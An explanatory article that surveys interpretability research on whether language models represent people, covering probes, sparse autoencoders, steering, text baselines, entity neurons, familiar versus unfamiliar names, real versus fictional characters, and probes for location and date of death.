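# Do language models represent people as physical, living beings? The interpretability evidence

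## What would count as representing a person as a physical, living being?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text. Interpretability research studies the numbers the network computes to make that prediction and tries to work out what they represent. Researchers have looked for representations of grammar, the positions of pieces on a game board, the difference between true and false statements, and the locations of cities. Some have also looked for properties of people, such as the year someone died, whether a sentence describes someone in pain, or how old the user seems to be.

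It is harder to tell whether such findings show that a model represents a person. Someone might type to a chatbot, "My sister Ruth has swallowed far too many paracetamol tablets. She's at her flat in Leeds and says she feels fine." A current chatbot will almost certainly tell the user to call an ambulance. What inside the model produces that answer?

It could be associations between words. "Swallowed", "too many" and "tablets" turn up together in texts about overdoses, texts about overdoses mention ambulances, and a network with these regularities built into it can get from the message to the advice although nothing in it stands for Ruth. Or the model might hold something closer to what a human reader has in mind, which is one particular woman, in a flat, in a city, whose liver the drug is damaging while she feels well. (People who overdose on paracetamol often do feel fine for the first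 day. The most cheerful words in the message sit right next to the danger.)

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied the parts of that fuller picture one at a time. They have asked how models represent who a person is, where and when she lives, whether she is alive, what her body is like and what can happen to it, and whether something is harming her. The user is a separate case because a model also picks up things about whoever is typing, here a brother or sister who is probably frightened. The model also has to link each part to the right person, so that it attributes the flat and the damaged liver to Ruth rather than to her sibling.

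The answer matters for AI safety because a model that has learned concern for people from human writing can apply that concern to an actual person only if it represents that person. But a model could represent Ruth in perfect detail and still be indifferent to her.

Philosophers usually draw that line between mental states whose job is to match the world, such as beliefs, and those that move us to make the world match them, such as desires. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) limits its account to states of the first kind. Such states can serve different goals, just as a street map is equally useful to a paramedic and a burglar.

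### From text to activations

A language model cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and more arithmetic changes the list at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

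An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Researchers use "internal representation" to mean a pattern in these numbers.

At the bottom of the stack, a token's list of numbers depends only on that token, so "Ruth" starts out with the same numbers in the overdose message as in a commentary on the Bible. Attention then adds context from earlier tokens. This matters more for names than for most words, because a name is often split into several tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, splits 97% of the names in a large collection of places and historical figures. Since information flows only forwards through the text, the last token of a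 name is the first position where the model can combine the whole name, and Barenholtz takes the activation from there.

### The tools

The main tool is the *linear probe*. Suppose researchers have 5,000 messages, half of them about someone in mortal danger. They run every message through the model and save the activation *h* at one layer. The probe predicts "danger" or "no danger" from the weighted sum *w·h + b*, where *w* has one weight for each number in *h* and *b* is a constant. The researchers fit *w* and *b* on some of the messages and score the probe on the rest.

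A property is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations. For a quantity such as year of death, researchers usually score the probe with R², the share of the variation that its predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no property, they often report the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

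A good probe shows that information is present in a model in an accessible form, but not that the model does anything with it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) spells out a stronger assumption behind some probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. This seems too generous, because a weighted sum over thousands of numbers is flexible. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that it may well pick out some simple aspect of the world that the rest of the network never uses.

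A probe also answers only the question that researchers thought to put. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to look without a question in hand. The motive is that single numbers inside a network tend to carry several concepts at once, a difficulty that *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that stretches an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *x* from it:

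*z* = σ(*x*W_enc + b_enc), and rebuilt *x* = *z*W_dec + b_dec

The W's and b's are the autoencoder's learned weights, and the function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero. Each entry of *z*, together with the direction it adds back into the activation, is a *dictionary feature*. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes one in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B that is associated with "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

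Features come without labels, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a person, or more often another language model, summarise what they share. Liu and Deng object that such labels are correlational. This matters here because a feature that becomes active on Ruth's message might be labelled "person in medical danger" when it really responds to hospital vocabulary.

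Liu and Deng's remedy is to set the feature to zero and observe how the output changes. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature that their method tied to a coherent group of words changed the model's score for the associated word more than removing a comparable feature did. But only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met their criterion for a coherent group, which used thresholds they chose themselves, so many features may have no clear verbal meaning.

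Unlike those two tools, *steering* intervenes in the model. Researchers add a direction to the activations and see how the output changes. Li and colleagues discuss a precursor from 2017, in which Alec Radford and his co-authors trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose value tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made the network write positive ones.

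An experiment like that shows that a pattern *can* drive the output, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that pattern to reach its answer. The effect may also be mostly on vocabulary, since a hard push along a direction associated with "urgent" and "grave" is likely to make any model use words like these, whoever the text is about.

*Patching* is more targeted. A researcher runs the model on Ruth's message, then on a copy in which she took two tablets. The researcher then reruns the original message, replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from the copy, and checks whether the advice becomes less cautious. If it does, that activation carries information about the dose that affects the advice. But the swap also transfers anything else the activation encodes, and *Comprehension Without Competence* adds that the results may apply only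 to the model studied.

With enough patching, researchers can trace a *circuit*, the subset of a model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. This comes closest to an explanation, but the circuit may not follow any overall procedure. *Comprehension Without Competence* cites work on arithmetic in which the circuitry turned out to be a "bag of heuristics", a collection of overlapping pattern detectors. The circuit behind "call an ambulance" could be similar. Even a circuit with a clear procedure would explain only one behaviour on a narrow family of inputs, so it would not show what else the model represents about Ruth.

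### Four tests

Each of the following is harder to pass than the one before it.

1. *Decodable.* A probe can predict the property from the activations.
2. *Decodable beyond the wording.* The probe does better than a predictor that has only simple features of the text to go on.
3. *Used.* When researchers change the pattern in the activations, the model's output changes in the way that the supposed meaning of the pattern predicts.
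4. *Bound to one individual.* The activations tie the property to one particular person, together with that person's other properties.

Most of this has precedents. Li and colleagues propose criteria for saying that a network has a "world model", and they write them as mathematics. Let *w* be a state of the world (Ruth in her flat, poisoned), α the process that turns it into text (her sibling, typing), f₁ the part of the network that turns text into activations, and *g* a simple function such as a linear probe. The activations contain a model of some aspect of the world if

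g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is the short description that a human observer would give, for instance "alive, in danger". Reading the activations gives the same result as looking at the world.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so they add conditions. The world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the description directly from the input. It counts as *emergent* only if the task did not require it. For example, a network trained to flag medical emergencies would have to represent emergencies, so that representation would not be emergent. The world model counts as *causal* if the description read from the activations predicts some aspect of the network's output.

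Their definition is weaker than one might want. It covers the present state of the world but not the ability to work out what happens next, so a model could satisfy it without being able to predict what will happen to Ruth by Thursday. They also expect approximations that mix a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they speculate that the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a world model that operates only in some contexts.

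On Yetman's philosophical account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can use that information, using it enables *robust* behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances), and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism. Yetman contrasts this with Jacqueline Harding's proposal, which defines representation relative to one task at a time. Yetman's broader requirement seems right for Ruth's case. If her danger affected the model when the user asked for medical advice but not when the same user asked for help with an email to her employer, the model would have something more like a routine for handling overdoses than an understanding of her condition.

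Yetman mainly argues against the view that language models are giant look-up tables of stored questions and answers. The best-known evidence against this view comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. After being retrained on data that lacked a quarter of the game's possible lines of play, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time across the full game, compared with 99.99% before.

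Even so, showing that a model does more than look up stored answers does not show that it represents Ruth herself. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent features of the world or only features of text. A network could go well beyond stored answers by making thorough use of a rich, general representation of how people write about overdoses.

Causal experiments help to narrow this down when they test specific consequences. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates this with Othello-GPT. A probe that recovers the board from the network's activations proves little, because the probe might be reconstructing the board itself from a mere record of the moves. Researchers have strong evidence that the network itself tracks the board in its activations if they edit those activations so that a given square counts as black, and the network's predicted moves change to fit the edited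 board. These edits worked in Othello-GPT.

None of these papers requires binding, and representations of board squares or moods may not need it. Representations of people do, because a text often mentions several people. Suppose the message continues, "Her daughter Amy is asleep next door." The activations could then encode danger, sleep, a woman and a child, each decodable and each affecting the output, without linking the danger to Ruth and the sleep to Amy.

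The gap between use and binding is more than a logical possibility. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions such as fear and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Steering along these directions changes what the model does, yet they report that the directions do not, by themselves, keep track of how any particular character feels. They respond to whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. (The model may be able to recover who felt what by attending back to earlier tokens, they add, which is a different mechanism and a harder one to pin down.)

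### The text baseline

The probe that detects mortal danger from 5,000 messages might get 95% of unseen messages right. But if nearly all the dangerous messages contain "overdose", "bleeding" or "unconscious", counting these three words might also get 95%. In that case, the probe could equally have found a representation of people at risk or just the word "bleeding", which the model has to encode in some form because it was in the input.

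The remedy is a *text baseline*, or *floor*, which measures how well simple features of the text predict the same property without using the model under study. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a similar check, comparing a probe's score with its score on a control task to see how much the probe could simply memorise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as a way to estimate shared information. They concluded that BERT, an earlier language model from Google, held at most 12% more information about the grammatical property they studied than their control did. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, then measured what a representation adds beyond a baseline.

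One point from this older work is that an activation computed only from the input can't contain more information about a property than the full input does. "Beyond the wording" therefore means information that simple features of the text do not make available, and that the model supplies through computation or through what it learned in training.

The two common kinds of baseline test different things. One counts short strings of letters or words and fits a predictor to the counts, using the same examples that the probe had. This predictor has no prior knowledge of what words mean. It can learn that "bleeding" goes with danger if the examples show it, but it can't learn what paracetamol is.

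The other uses *static word vectors*, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word. In the sets Barenholtz uses, each list has 300 numbers. A program computes a word's list from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. One set, GloVe, comes from six billion words of Wikipedia and newswire. To represent a sentence, Barenholtz averages the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

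Vectors like these carry outside knowledge, since "paracetamol" will lie somewhere near "overdose" and "liver", but they don't change with context. In Barenholtz's example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Averaging also discards word order, so "Ruth poisoned Amy" and "Amy poisoned Ruth" get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore treats the result as a lower bound on what word associations can support. That bound is already high, because these vectors reproduce much of the decoding that researchers had taken as evidence of something richer in language models.

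A probe that beats letter counts but only matches static vectors shows that the model encodes some information about words that doesn't depend on the sentence they appear in. That would not be enough to show that the model represents Ruth as a physical, living being.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint of October 2026, turns the comparison into a single number. Alongside the floor it needs a *ceiling*, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The distance between the two is the *headroom*. For a numerical property T, Garg defines the floor as 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), where O stands for the simple features. In words, it is the share of the variation in T that disappears once one knows O. The ceiling is the same expression with the full input in place of O. Then

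recovered share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, a probe predicts whether the person in a message is in danger with a score of 0.85, simple word counts score 0.80, and the maximum is 1. Although 0.85 looks close to perfect, the probe recovers only a quarter of the possible improvement over word counts (0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25). If word counts scored 0.10, the same probe score would give a recovered share of 0.83.

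Headroom can disappear because the floor is too high or the ceiling is too low. When a probe tests whether a person is alive, for example, the words alone give the answer if everyone in the data is either a medieval king or a current footballer, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the only evidence is "Ruth isn't answering her phone", no reader could tell whether she is alive, so the ceiling drops towards the floor. In both cases, we learn almost nothing about the model from a probe score, high or low.

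Garg tried the method on an artificial problem in which the floor and ceiling have exact values. Small networks received simulated bundles of scientific studies and had to infer how much the studies in each bundle truly disagreed in order to weight them properly. When Garg moved the networks to noisier data, the main probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the recovered share of the range between them went from 0.78 to 0.82. The noisier data contained less information, but the networks extracted about the same share of it as before, so the lower probe score did not show that their internal representation had broken down.

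The floors vary widely on real data. For scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, probe scores of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another correspond to similar recovered shares, 57% and 52%, because the floors were 0.60 and 0.13. Garg also recalculated four published claims about language models. Some held up, including most of the evidence that models encode where places are, but others did not, such as the probes for users' age and education, which do no better than the wording alone.

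A probe can provide evidence even when the baseline is high, as it is for Othello-GPT. A predictor that knows who placed each disc, but not which discs have since flipped, gets the colour of a square right 80% of the time. A linear probe that classifies squares as "black, white or empty" reaches only 74%, so it doesn't show that the model represents the board. A linear probe for "mine, theirs or empty" reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The model does represent the board, but the first probe used the wrong categories.

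Research on truth probes shows why a probe should be tested on a different kind of statement from the one it was trained on. A predictor based on wording alone can label statements that one number is larger than another as true or false with 97–99% accuracy, because the way the numbers are written reveals the answer. When trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the same predictor scores 49%, which is chance, while the published probes score 97%. The equivalent test for people would be to train a danger probe on overdoses and test it on drownings, where hardly any of the words that signal danger are the same.

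Garg's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who discloses that coding agents helped with the analysis, and it has not been peer reviewed. This hardly affects the formula, which is simple arithmetic with older ingredients, but it does matter for the particular floors. If someone finds a better predictor from text, the floors will rise, which would lower the recovered shares. Nobody can calculate the ceilings for language models, so Garg sets them to 1, which can only understate a positive share. When the headroom is tiny, small errors change the ratio a lot, and it is better to report the probe score and the floor side by side without dividing. The method also does not test whether a model uses what the probe finds.

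Another way to control for wording is to keep it constant. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" (Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol) and varied only the number. They measured activations just before the assistant's reply. According to Anthropic's own summary, as the dose approached life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction became less active.

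Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot handle this sort of test, since the words barely change. A determined sceptic could still say that a large number beside "mg" and "tylenol" is just another association, though a subtle one. The larger limitation is that the experiment tracked a pattern for fear at one moment in a conversation. It was not designed to test whether anything in the activations represented the state of the user's liver.

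## What does a model store about a named person?

Ruth has no Wikipedia article, so whatever a model represents about her has to come from the message. With famous people, the model can also draw on what it learned in training. If someone asks who Barack Obama's wife is, the only clue in the question is his name, and the model has to fill in the rest from training. Famous names are therefore a good place to look for information about a person that isn't in the input. That information might still be only a record of which words tend to occur together.

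### How several tokens become one name

A tokenizer can split the surname of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot into four tokens: "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". Some layers later, the model's representation at the "t" must contain enough information to distinguish Mandelbrot from everyone else whose name ends in that letter, because other parts of the model use that representation to retrieve facts about him.

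Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced this route in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took activations from questions about familiar names, patched them into questions about unfamiliar ones, and checked which swaps restored the model's original prediction. The route resembled the one earlier researchers had found in other models.

1. In the early layers, some attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) carry information from the first pieces of the name to its last token.
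2. The other half of each layer, a block of neurons called the MLP, adds information that the model learned to associate with the whole name.
3. Heads in later layers, working at the position where the answer will go, attend back to the last token of the name and copy over the attribute that the question asks for.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, measured how much of a name reaches its last token by trying to recover the name from the activation there. They used names from a standard collection of news text, and 87% of these names have two or more tokens. They saved the activation at a name's last token and fed it back into the same model, in the place where the numbers for a word normally go. Alongside it they put a second list of numbers, trained to act as an instruction to write out the name. They gave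 the model no other input and did not change its weights.

Several small models, including Microsoft's Phi-2, reproduced up to about 65% of the names exactly, with the best results in the middle layers. To test whether an activation just records the last few tokens, whatever they are, Morand and colleagues repeated the procedure with random runs of three tokens. Phi-2 recovered only 9% of those. They also found that a name's frequency in a large body of training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

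Given the activation for the Italian footballer Roberto Mancini, Phi-2 wrongly wrote "Carlo Mazzone", the name of an Italian football manager. For the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen, it produced the cross-country skier Bjørn Dæhlie, also Norwegian. The model may have kept the nationality and line of work but lost the individual. The errors may also reflect similar names, since Mancini and Mazzone are both Italian surnames beginning with M and both Norwegians' names contain "Bjørn". The scoring also counted "Yangon" as a wrong answer for "Rangoon", although both names refer to the same city.

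When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the sentence the name came from, its score rose from 64% to 93%. For rarer names, the model seems to retrieve part of the name from the text when needed instead of storing all of it. This takes more than copying, since Phi-2 got at most 19% of the random strings right even with the text in view. It has learned where names begin and end. A model needs at least something like this to treat Ruth as one item, though Phi-2 also does this for names of things, such as the Eiffel Tower.

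Facts can also be read from the last token. Morand and colleagues used only 50 examples to fit a linear map (a matrix of weights plus a constant) from the activation for a landmark to the activation for its country. On new landmarks, the model then wrote the right country 74% of the time. They report similar results for other relations, including a person's native language. I would not count the native-language result for much, because it could come from the wording of the name. A name like Guenther Huber suggests the language, and the study has no baseline that uses only the spelling.

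Researchers found no point at which the representation of a name is complete. Switching off any single attention or MLP block after the first layer made almost no difference to the resulting activation.

### Neurons for particular people

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that, in one model, switching on a single neuron is often enough to make the model recall facts about a particular person or place. They call such neurons *entity cells*, after an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a brain might have one cell for one's grandmother.

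A neuron in an MLP block checks the activation for one pattern. The more strongly it finds the pattern, the more it adds of its own fixed list of numbers. To find entity cells, Yona and colleagues took 200 popular names from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron at the last token of the name and rescaled its activity against its usual level on 399 general prompts. Then they gave each neuron the score

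S = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

where *z* is the rescaled activity across the prompts about one name. A neuron scores well if it departs a lot from its usual level and does so whatever the prompt asks. The top scorer is the candidate cell for that name. Since some neuron always comes top, finding a candidate proves nothing until someone intervenes on it.

They did this in seven models and got the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, where 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. To suppress a cell, they multiplied its activity by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, on a scale that compares it with normal recall and with recall for unfamiliar names. Its recall of facts about Trump hardly changed, at 0.996.

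Yona and colleagues call a candidate cell trustworthy if it passes this kind of test without otherwise disrupting the model, and 131 of the 200 did. People had a trustworthy cell less often than places did (26 of 48 people, compared with 56 of 82 places). Most of the remaining names are films, television series and the like, and 45 of those 64 had one, including "Happy Birthday to You", so having a dedicated cell does not distinguish people from other named things.

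For the opposite experiment, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activation at X to an average over many names. Then they switched on one cell. They tested this on the 109 of 262 questions that the model could answer with the real name. With the original name's cell on, the start of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63% of cases. With a different name's cell, or with only the average, the figure was 2%. They chose the best strength separately for each name, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

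This is good evidence that the cells can affect recall, but weaker evidence that the model depends on them. A factor of −3 replaces a cell's contribution with three times its opposite, so the model may be failing because of what the researchers added. That would fit with the finding by Morand and colleagues, in other models, that no single block after the first layer is indispensable.

In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron ranked first for most misspellings of Obama's name, another for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for Paris in several scripts. The Paris result is the most persuasive evidence that a neuron can represent the thing named rather than the string of letters, since the tokens can be completely different in each script. But the published list of neurons also shows Helen of Troy sharing a neuron with Troy, Atlético de Madrid with Madrid, and the Empire of Japan with Japan. In each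 pair the longer name ends in the shorter one, and the search looked only at the last token, so some neurons seem to represent only the final word. The neuron shared by Helen of Troy and Troy passes the suppression test for Troy but fails it for Helen, as expected if it represents the city.

The results carried over well to the chat version of the same model, where 190 of the 200 names kept the same top neuron. They carried over badly to models from other developers:

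| Model | Trustworthy cells, of 200 | Of these, restored facts when switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family, gave weaker results. Other models may spread information about a name over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

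### Familiar and unfamiliar names

An entity cell is specific to one name. Ferrando and colleagues found more general dictionary features, which respond to whether the model can recall any facts about a name.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma for facts about each. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. They then picked the features whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, to exclude features that worked only for one category, such as cities.

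In Gemma-2-2B, the top-ranked "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". In a further check, the unknown feature was active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected.

The researchers next steered the chat version of the model, which often declines a question when it lacks the facts. It declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when they turned up the known feature. Across 100 questions about unknown names, however, turning up the known feature only slightly reduced the number of refusals. Turning up the unknown feature had a much larger effect. The model refused almost every question, and it also declined a question about a well-known player. The steering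 was strong, about twice the size of the activation itself, but the researchers used random features at the same strength as a control.

Part of the mechanism is in the later attention heads that retrieve facts. These heads normally attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. Turning up the feature for unfamiliar names at the last token of a name makes the heads attend to that token less, so they retrieve fewer facts.

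Later work has confirmed the signal but complicated its use. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 upwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.000. But the overall size of the list of numbers that the model looks up for the name, before the first layer, already gives 83% accuracy, perhaps because names like "Norlandia" look invented. One attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993, so the signal is a matter of degree and follows how well the model knows a name.

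Galeone and colleagues mostly failed to steer the model's behavior. They found a dictionary feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. Adding a direction computed from the difference between the two groups of names made the model fabricate more. These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues, because the amplified feature is in layer 22, and the fact-fetching heads that Ferrando and colleagues singled out are in layers 18 and 20 and have already run by then. Ferrando and colleagues used features from the middle of the network, early enough to influence those heads.

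Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, studied the same contrast without a probe or a dictionary. He subtracted the activation for one name from the activation for another and looked at which words in Phi-2's vocabulary best matched the difference. Real names such as Nikola Tesla produced related facts, while invented ones such as Helena Brandström produced only fragments of the name. He says these examples are hand-picked illustrations.

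All of these signals concern what the model has learned about a name. Ferrando and colleagues drew their players from Wikidata, so most of the "unknown" ones had real careers that Gemma did not recall. The same feature also responds to Wilson Brown, who never existed, and Ruth would presumably count as unknown too. Sherlock Holmes would presumably count as known, because a model can recall many facts about him. Such a signal is useful for deciding whether to answer a question, but it does not separate real people from invented ones.

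### Real people and fictional ones

The list of people in the entity-cell study includes Abraham Lincoln, Apollo, Krishna and King Arthur. Yona and colleagues grouped them that way, so the list isn't evidence that the model groups gods with presidents. Their suppression test also doesn't distinguish people who existed from gods, since Thor and Rama have trustworthy cells but George Washington and Mark Twain do not.

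To separate being real from being familiar, researchers need names that are famous but fictional. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) has a set that includes such names, although it was built to test whether changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents also damages its ability to tell real things from made-up ones. The 146 names include ten real people, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, and ten fictional characters, such as Harry Potter, Elizabeth Bennet and Barney the Dinosaur. Another nine are names like Caldrin Opley, which the team invented and then searched for on the web to make sure that nobody has them.

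Researchers put each name into prompts like "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. On a subset of the names, the unmodified Qwen3-14B gave "real" an average probability of 91% for real names, 7% for fictional ones and 6% for invented ones. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B gave 92%, 8% and 21%. On this evidence, a model's answers distinguish being famous from being real. For example, Harry Potter is about as famous as anyone, and Qwen gave him a 1% chance of being real.

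The gap is large partly because of how they chose the test. From 15 phrasings, they kept seven on which the unmodified models separated real names from made-up ones by a wide margin, and they removed the few names that a model got wrong. That was reasonable for their purpose, because measuring damage to a model requires a test it could pass beforehand. But the figures therefore can't show how reliably models make the distinction in general. One rejected phrasing, "In truth, Harry Potter is", produced no separation at all.

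To test what the activations hold, apart from what the models answer, Nutter and colleagues trained a truth probe on true and false statements about number comparisons, Spanish translations, cities and general facts. They then applied it to statements that real and fictional things exist. The training statements included nothing about fiction, so the probe could not have learned to look for words like "wizard". It still separated real from fictional with an AUC of 0.84 in both models. In Qwen, it gave real names an average score of 76% and made-up ones 45%, a much smaller gap than in the model's answers.

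This is the closest thing to a test of whether models internally mark people as real, but it has two weaknesses. The main scores pool people with companies, places, medicines and fictional computers, and 29 people would be too few for a precise separate score. It also lacks a text baseline. Texts about Harry Potter often contain words like "novel", "film" and "character", so a static word vector for his name might do as well as the probe. No published study appears to compare a probe with such a baseline on a large set of real and fictional people.

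The effect of training on invented documents is a further reason for caution. The documents described an AI system with peculiar habits and were unrelated to children's books, but after training on them, Qwen's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, averaged over four versions of the training. The effect was smaller when Nutter and colleagues had another model judge Qwen's full replies, which treated fictional names as real about 30% of the time. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar effect with 96 names, paired by type (a river with a river, a mineral with a mineral) so that the topic doesn't reveal the answer. Training on documents that assert a false fact reduced the gap between real and invented names from 0.94 to 0.62.

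If a model stored "fictional" as part of its information about Harry Potter, training on unrelated documents should not so easily lead it to call him real. Its answer may depend instead on a general tendency to call things real, which the training shifted for every name at once. The truth probe's results don't quite fit this explanation. After the same training, the probe's average rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up names and fell from 76% to 60% for real names. The model's answers and activations changed differently, so at least one of them is a poor guide to whether the model represents someone as having lived.

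## Do models place people in space and time?

Every real person lives in a particular place and time. Ruth's location matters because an ambulance needs an address, and her sibling gives part of one by mentioning a flat in Leeds. A model could copy the word "Leeds" into its answer without representing anything about the city. A human reader also knows roughly where Leeds is and, if a person is famous, roughly when they lived. Researchers have found a lot of this kind of background information in language models, but most of it concerns places, and they disagree about how to interpret it.

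### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from a model's activations. They collected six datasets. Three list places with their coordinates: 39,585 around the world (such as cities, lakes and cathedrals), 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain dates: 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates.

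The historical figures are the only people among the entities the paper studies. Its well-known maps show places, and a model could represent the layout of Leeds perfectly in its activations without representing anything about who lives there.

The historical figures are also an unrepresentative sample of people. Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000, using Wikidata identification numbers as a rough proxy for fame. About four in five died before 1815. Everyone on the list is dead, so it can't be used to test whether a model distinguishes the dead from the living.

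They ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and saved the activation at the last token. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

*A* holds the activations, one row per name, and *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights. This penalty matters because the probe has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each number it predicts, enough to memorise many incidental details of the training names.

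On names outside their training data, linear probes on the 70B model's activations reached an R² of 0.911 for the locations of places around the world and 0.835 for people's years of death. For the 7B model, the scores were 0.881 and 0.785. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible probe with 256 neurons hardly improved on the linear one. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name didn't help much either, so the model seems to represent a location whenever it processes the name of a place it has learned about, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than the researchers expected.

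Scores this high don't prove that the probe found a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might have a separate direction in its activations for each country, active for every place in that country, and no information about where the countries lie. The probe could then multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would put every town at the centre of its country, and the plot would look like a world map, but the geography would come from the coordinates the researchers supplied to train the probe.

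To check, they left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. They measured *proximity error*, which for each name is the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. With the 70B model, the average error for a country rose from 0.071 when it was in the training data to 0.164 when it was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. They regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human ones.

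For historical figures, leaving a whole century out of the probe's training data raised the error only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119. But this is an easier test, because a probe trained on the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries only needs to detect features that a person shares with both, and a weighted sum will then place that person in between.

### What the names give away

A place's name can reveal its location to someone who knows no geography. In Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, about a quarter of the place names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not reveal the location, but the name still contains "Iowa".

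Garg tested how well spelling alone predicts coordinates or dates by predicting them from counts of the two- to four-character strings in each name. The table compares these baseline scores with the probe scores for the 70B model.

| Dataset | Probe R², Llama-2-70B | Spelling floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
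| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
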